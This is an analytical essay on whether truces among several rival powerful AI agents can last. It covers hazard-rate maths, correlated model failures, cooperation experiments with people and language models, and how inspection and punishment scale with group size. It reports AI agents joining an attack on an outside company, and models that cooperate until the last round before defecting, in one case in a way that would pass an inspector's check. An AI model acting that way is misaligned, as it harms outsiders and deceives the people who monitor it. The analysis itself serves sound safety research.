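| Years of peace so far | Expected hazard, rate unknown | Chance of lasting this long, rate unknown | Chance of lasting this long, rate known to be 1% |
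|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 67% | 61% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 29% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | practically 0% |

At the start, the truce has a 29% chance of lasting 50 years. If it lasts that long, it has a 58% chance of lasting another 50. The chance rises because most groups with a high hazard rate have broken their truce by then, so a group whose truce has survived is more likely to have a low rate. Each group's own rate stays constant throughout, so the agents have not become any safer.

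The same mathematics appears in research on impatience. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes Sozou's result that someone who doesn't know the rate at which promised rewards disappear should expect the chance that a reward is still available after time t to fall as 1/(1 + kt) rather than exponentially. This result follows from a Gamma distribution with a = 1 for the unknown rate, as given in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*.

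It also leads to something close to Lindy's law, the rule that the longer a thing has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signals from alien technology, states the rule as an expected remaining life proportional to present age. With a = 2 and b = 200, which again gives an average rate of 1%, the expected remaining life of a truce among five agents is 40 years at the start and 90 years after it has lasted 50.

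Because a/t does not depend on N, an observer should expect about the same hazard from a group of ten as from a group of two if both have kept the peace for the same very long time. This is because the larger group has provided more evidence that its members are reliable. But it is not a reason to admit new members, who have not provided such evidence. If a group of five that has lasted 50 years takes in five more agents of the same kind, its expected hazard doubles from 1.4% to 2.9%.

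A record with no defections is also much weaker evidence about common shocks than about separate defections. Ten agents at peace for ten years provide 100 agent-years of evidence about separate defections, but only ten years of evidence about shocks. For an event that has never occurred, a standard 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the length of the record. That gives 3% a year for each agent defecting separately and 30% a year for shocks. Observing more agents over the same ten years would lower only the first limit.

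### How alike AI models are

Nobody has measured c for a truce among AI systems, but it could be high because AI systems are easy to duplicate. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances.

This makes it hard to decide what N should count. Suppose five developers each run 1,000 copies of their own model. If all the copies of a model always act alike, H is 5λ, as if there were only five agents. But if 0.1% of each copy's hazard is independent of the others', the 5,000 copies together add about another 5λ, doubling the total.

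Agents that share a base model are more likely to fail together. In a modelled example in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a single AI agent needs a reserve of $2,245 against rare, severe losses. With 256 independent agents, $153 each is enough, because few of them fail at once. If all 256 use the same base model, they need $782 each. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that one hostile prompt or unusual situation can make every agent built on the same language model fail, and their agreement can then be mistaken for a sign that they are right. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with the same blind spots are also less able to correct one another's errors, so they may be poor at guarding against one another's failures.

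Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If the same is true of failures to keep a truce, c could rise as the agents become more dangerous.

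Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because models with little in common can choose the same tempting wrong answer. A similar problem affects research on open-ended writing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that different models converge on the same ideas. The original test treated two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8. But 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed this test because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explained some of their similarity but not all of it.

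Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models from 20 providers. They estimated how differently each pair of models constructed answers from how well the two models' texts compressed as one file, and they corrected for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models chose them. Pairs that wrote more differently made the same mistakes somewhat less often. When groups of five models voted, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain was modest, partly because the models differed so little to begin with. Tieman and Markou conclude that the number of agents, providers or model families is a poor guide to whether a group will fail together.

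Making the same mistake in an exam is very different from breaking a truce, and models differ much more in their willingness to cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 kinds of game. The models were similarly skilled at coordination and strategy, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer was the best predictor of the rate, and Anthropic's four most advanced models were all between 69% and 71.5%. This suggests that c is high among one company's models and lower between companies, at least for deliberate defection.

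Affonso's games also contain something like a common shock, because the players knew that the prisoner's dilemma would end after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still did 57% of the time. A truce among agents like the Gemini models might seem stable for years and then lose all its members at once when they learned that it was about to end.

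A record of peace may also no longer apply once the agents are upgraded. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over several generations, while that of Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The calculation of what observers learn from a truce's survival assumes that the agents stay the same, so a developer that replaces its model every few months may be starting a new record each time.

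Most of these studies compare models two at a time, which could miss the worst kind of correlation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in safety research done by AI. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new AI is safe, but if all ten rely on the same false assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem. Bowkis and colleagues warn that results can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated, and that this dependence can change suddenly, for example when an AI gains an ability that every paper had ruled out. Rivals under a truce could likewise seem independent until a new capability gave all of them the same reason to defect.

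### Agents that influence one another

Agents with different origins can still defect together if they copy one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each an opinion on a two-sided question. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it the others' opinions and asked which side it supported. Across nine models and a hundred questions, the model's own preference and its tendency to follow the majority explained the answers well.

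When conformity was strong enough relative to preference, a group could settle on the side that its members would otherwise have rejected. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B, starting from an even split, came to favour gender self-identification over biological sex classification. When 90% of them started on the other side, the group nearly always stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues also took a group of 50 and added 35 agents that never changed position. The group switched sides and didn't switch back after the researchers removed the newcomers. But on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't get stuck on the gender question.

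Stating an opinion has no consequences for these agents, so the experiment can't show how many would follow a rival into war. Outside the laboratory, many agents have taken part in a harmful act together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents that were in contact with one another joined an attack on an outside company in July 2026. Those agents also had the same developer, so the incident can't show how much was due to similar training and how much to their influence on one another.

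Common shocks occur at a rate of cλ however many agents there are, but any of the N agents can start a wave of imitation. If s is the chance that one defection sets off all the others, imitation causes mass defections at a rate of about Nλs. With λ at 1% a year and s at 5%, that is 0.1% a year for two agents, 0.5% for ten and 5% for a hundred. Imitation therefore combines the main worry of each opposing view, because a larger group has more members that might defect first, and the agents that should stop the first defector join it instead. Limiting contact between agents could reduce s, but it would also make it harder for them to warn one another about a defector.

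## Does each agent become likelier to defect in a larger group?

An agent that would never copy a defector might still attack first because it fears that another agent is about to. The more rivals it has, the more likely at least one of them is to defect, so its own hazard rate, λ, may rise with N. The calculations so far have mostly treated λ as independent of N.

Letting λ vary with the number of agents, N, can make a large difference. Suppose λ is 1% a year when there are two agents. If it stays at 1%, ten agents have an aggregate hazard of 10% a year and a 37% chance of keeping their truce for ten years. If λ instead grows in proportion to N, each of the ten agents has a λ of 5%, the aggregate hazard is 50% a year, and the chance falls to 0.7%. The case for consolidation also gets stronger, because merging five agents into two would then cut the aggregate hazard by 84% instead of 60%.

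λ might also fall as the group grows, since an attacker would have more rivals to beat. But without containment, ten agents are safer than two only if each is less than a fifth as likely to defect.

### How much trust cooperation takes

The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ g/(1 + g), doesn't depend on N, the number of agents, so if peace is stable between two agents, it is also stable among ten with the same payoffs, provided each is sure the others will cooperate. Group size matters because of strategic uncertainty, the doubt about whether the others will cooperate. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) work out how sure an agent has to be when a single defector ends the peace for everyone.

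As before, a period of peace is worth 1 to each agent and a period of conflict 0. Let x be how much more an agent gets in that period by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do. If all the others cooperate, it gets 1 by cooperating and 1 + x by defecting. If any of them defects, it gets −x by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

In return, the agent may get a peaceful future. Suppose that every agent either follows grim trigger or always defects. If all the others follow grim trigger, an agent that cooperates gets 1 in every later period, and those periods are worth δ + δ² + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). If even one of the others always defects, conflict follows whatever the agent does. So if Q is the probability that all the others cooperate, cooperation is worthwhile when

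Qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ x

An agent that expects each of the N − 1 others to cooperate with probability p, independently, has Q = p^(N−1). The lowest p at which it should cooperate is therefore

p* = [(1 − δ)x/δ]^(1/(N−1))

With x = 1, the trust that an agent needs in each of the others is:

| Number of agents | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 69% | 22% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

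At δ = 0.75, an agent will cooperate only if it sees at least a one in three chance that everyone else will, whatever the size of the group. An agent that gives each rival an 85% chance of cooperating would therefore cooperate in a group of four, where the chance that all three others cooperate is 61%, but defect in a group of ten, where the chance that all nine do is 23%. Patience helps a great deal because it gives the future more weight relative to today's losses, but in a group of a hundred even very patient agents need nearly complete trust in each rival.

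In the model, everyone knows after the first period whether the peace will last, so the formula applies most directly to whether a truce starts. But doubts can return later, for example when a new member joins, a developer replaces its model or a data centre burns down for no clear reason. Suppose such an event leaves every agent thinking that each of the others is 80% likely to keep the truce. With δ at 0.75 and x at 1, five agents would all keep it, because they need only 76%. Six agents would need slightly more than 80%, so all six would defect. Such an event can therefore act as a common shock, and a smaller loss of confidence is enough to make a larger group defect.

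### Experiments with pairs, fours and tens

In their main experiment, Boczoń and colleagues tested the formula on 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student played 20 games with changing partners. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing, so δ was 0.75. In the high-cost version, a player whose partners all cooperated got $20 for cooperating or $29 for defecting. If any partner defected, the player got $2 for cooperating or $11 for defecting. In the low-cost version, defecting paid $1 more than cooperating instead of $9 more. Players learned only whether all their partners had cooperated.

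In the last five games, once the students had some experience, they cooperated this often:

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Trust needed (p*) | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

When the cost was $9, increasing the group from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation. A group of four cooperated fully only once in 1,145 rounds.

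The $1 version is a better test because it lowers the trust needed in a group of four to 33%, the same as for pairs at $9. If only the formula mattered, groups of four at $1 and pairs at $9 should cooperate equally often. They nearly did in later rounds, but in the first round the groups of four were much more willing to cooperate. A group can still fail when most of its members want peace, since if four players each cooperate 79% of the time, independently, all four do so only 39% of the time.

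The cost of cooperating had to fall by a factor of nine to make up for two extra players. At that rate, it would have to fall by a factor of 6,561, to about a seventh of a cent, to make up for eight. Nobody could make a truce that cheap to keep, so large groups would need some other source of trust.

Similarity is one possible source of this trust. If an agent expected all the others to make the same choice, their number wouldn't matter, because trusting one would mean trusting them all. The students didn't think this way. The model that best explained their choices in Boczoń and colleagues' study gave about 9% weight to the idea that all partners would act alike in the first round, and 3% in later rounds. AI systems might have better reason to expect it, especially if they are copies of one model. If an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its nine rivals will all act alike, and otherwise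 expects them to act independently, the trust it needs in each of them falls from 89% to 65%. Similarity exposes agents to common shocks, but it could also make it easier for them to trust one another.

Another possibility is to let the group succeed without everyone's cooperation. In a further version of the experiment, a group of four needed only two cooperators. The students still cooperated less often than in ordinary pairs, because each could hope that two others would cooperate instead. Earlier, letting a truce survive a single defector cut the annual risk among ten agents by a factor of about 22, but only if each agent's own chance of defecting stayed the same. If agents behave like these students, some may defect because they expect the truce to survive without their cooperation.

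### Changing the size of an existing group

Some students switched group sizes halfway through, with the cost still at $9. When they went from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% and stayed near that level. This is encouraging for consolidation, since people who had learned to distrust one another in a larger group began cooperating more almost immediately in a smaller one.

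Students who went from pairs to groups of four kept cooperating at first, but their cooperation fell to 17% over the next ten games. A truce that admits new members might likewise look as sound as before for a while, which its founders could mistake for evidence that the expansion was safe.

### The same incentives in groups of two to nine

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested more group sizes, with 142 people in Düsseldorf playing in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. A player's earnings depended on what share of the others cooperated, so one defector did less damage than in Pittsburgh. The rewards for full cooperation, full defection and acting alone were the same at every group size, as was the patience needed to make cooperation stable. Games lasted a minute on average, and players could change their choice at any moment.

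In the half of the experiment where players could only cooperate or defect, average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of four or more rarely or never cooperated fully, and they lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three, but it didn't rise in larger groups.

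Strategic uncertainty is the natural explanation, because Martínez-Martínez and Normann held the other incentives constant, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Players who found they were cooperating alone could switch almost at once, so they lost very little by trying. By the formula, under the basic payoffs, players in a group of nine needed to think each of the others was only about 45% likely to cooperate, yet cooperation collapsed. The formula predicts the direction of the effect well but may underestimate how much trust people want before they take a risk.

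The players' self-descriptions give mixed support. Players who described themselves as more trusting cooperated more, as expected, but those who described themselves as more willing to take risks cooperated less, even though cooperation was supposed to be the risky choice.

In the other half of the experiment, players could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. Cooperation was much lower than with two options, even in small groups. Players could have started cautiously and built up trust, but few were willing to raise their level and wait for the others to follow. Rivals trying to reach a truce in small steps, such as each switching off a few data centres at a time, could run into the same problem.

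Group size mattered less when cooperation was already difficult. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann doubled the gain from being the only defector, they found no clear effect of group size, because even small groups cooperated less. If rival AI systems already have a strong reason to attack, adding more may do little to raise λ because it is already high.

### Fear without temptation

In all these games, a player gains by betraying a cooperative group. A group can also fail when nobody has that temptation. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports such failures in a weakest-link experiment, where each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone's earnings rose with the lowest level in the group, and any effort above that level was wasted. If a group had settled on 7, a player could only lose by choosing less.

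According to MobLab, a company that runs the game in classrooms, any of the seven levels is stable if everyone chooses it, and level 7 is both the best and the riskiest. Pairs who stayed together mostly reached the highest level, while large groups fell to the lowest. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) wrote that strategic uncertainty appeared to drive the results, which standard ways of choosing between stable outcomes could not explain.

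A simpler version shows why group size matters so much. Suppose players can choose only 1 or 7, and effort costs half of what it earns when everyone makes it. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will do the same. A player with one partner needs 50% confidence in that partner, but a player in a group of fifteen needs about 95% confidence in each of the other fourteen.

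Five AI systems could drift into conflict even if none of them wished to conquer the others. Each might keep a few weapons in reserve in case another was doing the same, and discovering one reserve would give the rest a reason to build more. Making the agents less greedy would not be enough to prevent this, because the conflict comes from what they believe about one another.

### What talking changes

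Communication had a larger effect than anything else Boczoń and colleagues tried. Cooperation had almost disappeared in the high-cost game for four players. When the players could exchange messages freely before each game, cooperation rose to 95% in the first round and 80% in later rounds.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021), an earlier version of the research, reports how students behaved before and after they were allowed to talk. They played the first ten games in silence and often failed to cooperate. Cooperation rose quickly once they could talk. By the last five games, 99% cooperated in the first round, and in about three quarters of later rounds a player's three partners all cooperated.

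The same messages did much less in another version that Vespa and colleagues ran, where the chance of a further round was only one in two. At that δ, a player gains nothing by cooperating even if it is certain the others will, so p* is 100%. Messages can remove doubts about what the others will do, but they can't give players a reason to keep their promises. With messages, 30% of players cooperated in the first round and only 4% afterwards.

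A truce starts with an agreement, so its members will have talked. The near-total failure of the silent groups therefore probably understates the chance that ten rivals could agree to a truce. It may be a better guide to a crisis, when a government or an AI system has minutes to decide whether a rival is attacking and may not believe what the rival tells it.

Messages were also easier to believe in the laboratory than they would be between rival AI systems. All four students faced the same payoffs and knew it, so each could see that the others would benefit from keeping their word. An AI system can't directly observe how patient a rival is or how much it would gain from an attack. A rival with a new weapon would have good reason to keep sending the same friendly messages.

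### When a larger group cooperates more

Larger groups sometimes cooperate more. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, ran two online games in which each person chose once. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player could pay 10 cents to give the other players 30 cents to share. People cooperated less in groups of eleven than in pairs. In a public goods game, players could put up to 10 cents each into a pool, and every member received an amount equal to half the pool. People contributed more in groups of forty than in groups of four.

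The games differ in how much each player earns when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, each earned 30 cents at both group sizes. In the public goods game, each earned 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of forty. Each game was played only once, so players had no future cooperation to lose by defecting, and the results provide little evidence about deterrence. But they suggest that people will accept the risk of cooperating in a large group if the benefit grows with the number who cooperate.

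Whether peace works like this is an open question. More members could mean more trade and more knowledge to share, which would give each agent more to lose by breaking the truce. But if the agents are dividing a fixed stock of energy, land or computer chips, each gets less as the group grows. Suppose peace is worth 1 per period to each of two agents, the same total is split equally in a larger group, and the cost of cooperating doesn't change. Relative to the value of peace, x is 1 with two agents, 2 with four and 3 with six. At δ = 0.75, the trust needed rises from 33% to 87% and then to 100%. With more than six agents, peace isn't stable even if they trust one another completely.

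### AI models in groups of 4 and 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups than the laboratory studies did. They asked three small commercial AI models to write strategies for selfish and public-spirited players and turn them into programs. Then 512 simulated users ran these programs in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. Users tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by others who had earned more.

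After 2,000 generations of copying, the results were as follows, where 0% welfare is the worst total that a group could earn and 100% the best:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Sharing a natural resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

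Part of the decline in the first game comes from weaker incentives. A player who contributed one unit got back half a unit in a group of four, but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Barcelo and Capraro kept this return at half a unit for both group sizes, which helps explain why they found the opposite effect.

Copying also works differently in small groups. If half of all users are public-spirited, about 6% of groups of four contain only such users. Those groups do well, which gives others a reason to copy them. A group of 64 with only public-spirited users would almost never occur by chance. In this process, owners replace their agents with more selfish ones, and no agent becomes more frightened as its group grows. Developers under commercial or military pressure could raise λ in the same way, even if each system would have kept the truce.

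The programs couldn't communicate, so the simulation is closer to the Pittsburgh groups that couldn't talk. Willis and colleagues also instructed half of the original strategies to be selfish, so their results show which attitude spreads when both are present, not how selfish AI systems would be without that instruction.

### One late shortfall

With only six agents, a small failure by one can make the whole group fail. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which six AI agents each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, an agent gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool has less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe may destroy everything the agents have kept. A fair share is 20 units each.

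Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents, which nearly always contributed exactly their fair share, reached the target in every game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed its share for nine rounds, which would have made it look perfectly reliable to an inspector, and then contributed nothing in the last, leaving the pool two units short.

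Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 made up for the same partner's shortfall because each agent contributed about 21 units on average instead of 20, a margin of about 5%. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than it had to, and one Grok agent was able to rescue most groups containing five Qwens. But generosity encouraged others to contribute less. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only about half its fair share when grouped with five Groks. A truce could use the same kind of margin against small breaches, for example by setting limits on computing power well below the dangerous level, but this wouldn't help against a breach that is catastrophic by itself.

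Huynh and colleagues also simulated a population in which agents copy those that earn more. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random. With a population of 30, from which groups of six were drawn at random, copying favoured Gemini, the fair-sharer, at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

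This doesn't contradict Willis and colleagues, who made the groups larger and kept the population the same. Within one group, the agent that contributes least always expects to end up with more than its partners, even if it has made everyone, including itself, poorer. In a larger population, agents can also compare themselves with members of other groups that succeeded. Unfortunately, a truce among all the world's powerful agents is more like the single group of six, because there is no other group with a better truce for them to copy.

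The models' cooperation also changed very little with the level of risk. Four of the five contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Several could work out which choice had the higher payoff and still didn't change what they did. If powerful AI systems keep a truce out of habit in this way, the trust formula won't describe them well, and λ may not rise with N as it seems to for people. But the habit depended partly on instructions. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed much less in the games without risk.

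### From small games to powerful agents

These experiments record how often a player cooperates in a short game, usually after a fresh start with new partners. Converting that into a hazard rate, or risk per year, would require knowing how often the members of a truce seriously reconsider whether to trust one another. A large group's need for trust may hardly matter if they reconsider once in 50 years, but it could outweigh all the other risks if they reconsider after every software update.

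The games also leave out the main reason λ might fall with N, which is that an AI system that wants to rule alone has to beat every rival, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. In the games, a player who defects doesn't have to defeat anyone, and no partner can destroy a defector. The deterrent effect of having to beat more rivals could outweigh the loss of trust, but it would do little to stop an agent that attacks because it expects to be attacked anyway.

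The difference in stakes also makes the comparison harder. The students in Pittsburgh took home about $19 on average, and those who trusted the wrong partners played again. An agent that trusts the wrong rival could be destroyed, which makes cooperation riskier than in the games. But a war could also destroy it, which makes peace more valuable. Because x is the cost of cooperating relative to the value of peace, it could be higher or lower for such agents than for the students. The AI studies used small, cheap models, and more capable ones might reason differently.

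The games with students also made cooperation unusually hard for large groups by hiding who had defected. Players in Pittsburgh knew only that somebody had defected, and players in Düsseldorf could count the defectors but not identify them. A player could therefore punish a defector only by refusing to cooperate with the whole group.

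## Can punishment keep pace with the number of agents?

Refusing to cooperate with the whole group after observing a defection is a collective punishment, because it affects every member. A targeted punishment affects only the defector. The difference matters a great deal in a larger group but hardly at all between two agents, since each knows that any breach it didn't commit was the other's.

Collective punishment can work in a group of any size if nobody ever breaks the truce by accident. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which N players choose in every period whether to cooperate. Each player's payoff is the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus a fixed cost c if that player cooperates. After each period, everyone sees the same signal, which is 0 if all players cooperated and 1 if anyone defected.

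Suppose the players use grim trigger, so that a single 1 ends cooperation forever. A player that always cooperates earns 1 − c in every period, which is worth (1 − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects earns at most 1, and only once. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile whenever δ ≥ c, regardless of N. If c = 0.6, a discount factor of 0.6 is enough for ten players or ten thousand. The signal doesn't have to identify the defector, because each player knows that its own defection would turn a 0 into a 1.

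### When accidents set off the punishment

Now suppose that each agent has a 1% chance per period of breaching the truce by accident, independently of the others, and that the signal can't distinguish an accident from an attack. Even if every agent means to comply, a period passes without a breach with probability 0.99^N. Punishment therefore begins after 1/(1 − 0.99^N) periods on average, which is about 50 periods for two agents, 10 for ten and 1.6 for a hundred. If a period is a month, the truce lasts on average about four years with two agents, less than a year with ten and about seven weeks with a hundred.

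Most of these breaches, such as running slightly more computer chips than the agreement allowed, might have done little harm by themselves. But the punishment turns each one into a general war, so it creates a weakest-link structure even where the agents' weapons don't.

A shorter punishment does less damage but has the same problem. If every breach leads to ten periods of conflict and then a fresh start, two agents spend 83% of their time at peace, ten agents 51% and a hundred agents 14%.

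Accidents also weaken the threat of punishment, because an agent has little reason to protect a peace that will soon end anyway. Suppose a period of peace is worth 1 and a period of conflict 0, with δ at 0.99. Without accidents, keeping the truce is worth 100 periods of peace. With accidents and grim trigger, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99^N), or about 34 periods for two agents, 9.6 for ten and 1.6 for a hundred. In the group of a hundred, an agent therefore gains from a surprise attack worth only two periods of peace.

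### How much information the group needs

A more detailed signal might help, so Sugaya and Wolitzky ask how much information a group needs. They measure information by channel capacity, C, the most that the public signal can reveal in one period about what all the members did. An on-off alarm has a capacity of at most one bit, while a report with a separate yes-or-no entry for each of a hundred agents can have up to 100 bits.

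Their first result is that cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. Whatever strategies the agents adopt, the average agent will then do roughly what it would do if there were no future. The reason is that the agents have to share the information. When their accidents are independent, the amounts that the signal reveals about each of them separately can't add up to more than C, so the average agent accounts for at most C/N per period. An agent with discount factor δ cares mainly about the next 1/(1 − δ) periods, or 100 periods if δ is 0.99. Over that time the group learns at most about

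C/((1 − δ)N)

about the average agent. With a one-bit alarm and δ at 0.99, this comes to 50 bits for each of two agents, 10 bits for each of ten and a tenth of a bit for each of a thousand. If the group learns almost nothing about an agent, its response can hardly depend on what that agent does, and the agent has hardly any reason to comply.

The formal limit on incentives grows with the square root of this quantity. Quadrupling the group without improving the signal therefore halves the limit on how much temptation the average member can resist. The limit is very loose when accidents are rare. With accidents at 1% and δ at 0.99, it doesn't rule out cooperation among a thousand agents with a one-bit alarm, although grim trigger fails in much smaller groups. So the result is a better guide to how fast the need for information grows than to the group size at which a particular truce would fail.

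Sharing the information more widely doesn't raise the limit. The limit stays the same if a trusted mediator sees the signal and privately advises each agent what to do. Rivals that pool their intelligence gain only if the pool contains something that none of them knew separately.

The limit applies to the average agent, so a group can still control a few strongly tempted members with little monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a seller who can cheat any number of buyers, while the buyers have no reason to cheat. However many buyers there are, only the seller needs watching. Likewise, if only three of a hundred AI systems could make an engineered virus, inspectors looking for viruses would need to watch only those three.

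The limit also depends on the accidents being independent. If they all have one shared cause, such as a bug, N drops out of the formula. The bug would set off the alarm occasionally, but the rest of the time the alarm would be silent and a single defection would stand out. Shared causes are bad for a truce in other ways, but they make a simple alarm more useful.

### Random audits with targeted punishment

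A group can do almost as well as this limit allows by inspecting its members at random and punishing only those that break the rules. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's version, each agent is equally likely to be inspected in every period, and everyone sees the results. Their second result is that when (1 − δ)N log N/C is small, the agents can use this scheme to sustain nearly any outcome that is clearly better for all of them than conflict.

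The proof divides time into long blocks. Each agent's score in a block depends only on its own inspections, and agents with better scores get better treatment in the next block. Lucky and unlucky inspections mostly cancel out over a long block, so most scores stay within the range that rewards and punishments in the next block can cover. Occasionally a score goes so far outside this range that the agent has nothing more to gain or lose from it, and the whole group has to change its behaviour for the rest of the block. A larger group is more likely to contain such an agent, and keeping that chance small adds log N to the condition.

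These two results give a rough range for the cost of monitoring. If a group grows from 10 agents to 100 and their patience stays the same, the first result implies that the group needs about 10 times as much information per period, and the second implies that about 20 times as much is enough. Inspectors would therefore have to check each agent one to two times as often as before. If the members split the bill equally, each would pay at most about double.

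Having every agent spy on every other would cost far more than sharing one inspectorate that publishes its findings. Ten agents watching one another make 90 pairs of watcher and watched, while a hundred make 9,900, or 110 times as many. Rivals in a large truce therefore have a strong financial reason to share an inspectorate, though they would have to trust it with their secrets.

If the budget can't grow, the agents have to be more patient. Their δ would have to rise from 0.9 in the group of ten to between 0.99 and 0.995 in the group of a hundred.

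Accidents do much less damage under this system, as a simple fine illustrates. Suppose that inspectors check a tenth of the agents in each period and that a breach gains an agent the value of 3 periods of peace. A fine worth about 30 periods of peace is enough to deter a breach, because a deliberate defector has a 10% chance of being fined. An agent that complies has only a 0.1% chance of being fined for an accident, so fines cost it about 3% of the value of peace on average, whether the group has ten agents or ten thousand.

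### Why collective punishment fails in large groups

The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they shared, but that a thousand people could not. With only two, he argued, each can see that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. Sugaya and Wolitzky's third result supports this view. If the agents rely on collective punishment, their patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), has to grow roughly exponentially with N.

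The result holds even if everybody sees exactly who did what, as long as the response makes all the members better or worse off together.

The best collective rule is to tolerate a few breaches and punish everyone when the number reaches a threshold. But no threshold works well. If each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of breaching the truce by accident in each period, a threshold of one starts a war in 63% of periods. Raising the threshold to five reduces that to 0.3%, but then a deliberate attack triggers a war only if exactly four other agents breach the truce in the same period. The chance of that is about 1.4%, so the threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker.

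This table shows the largest extra gain from an attack that each rule can deter when δ is 0.99, measured in periods of peace. In the last column, inspectors check a tenth of the agents each period. The group permanently expels any agent they catch, and the rest stay at peace.

| Number of agents | War after any breach | War at the best threshold | Expulsion of agents caught by random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
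| 2 | 33 | 33 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.6 | 8.9 |

Two agents do better with collective punishment, because the alarm in this example detects every breach and the inspectors miss nine in ten. With ten agents, the two systems work about equally well. With a hundred, individual punishment works better despite the missed breaches, because inspectors can identify who broke the truce and the alarm cannot.

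A group of a hundred agents could, in principle, match the pair's deterrent of 33 by going to war only when about 35 of them breached the truce in the same period. But a single attack would almost never trigger a war, so the agents would have to care about the next 10⁴⁰ periods or more to be deterred. Real groups that cooperate on a large scale, such as a maple syrup cartel in Quebec with more than 7,000 producers, punish individual offenders instead.

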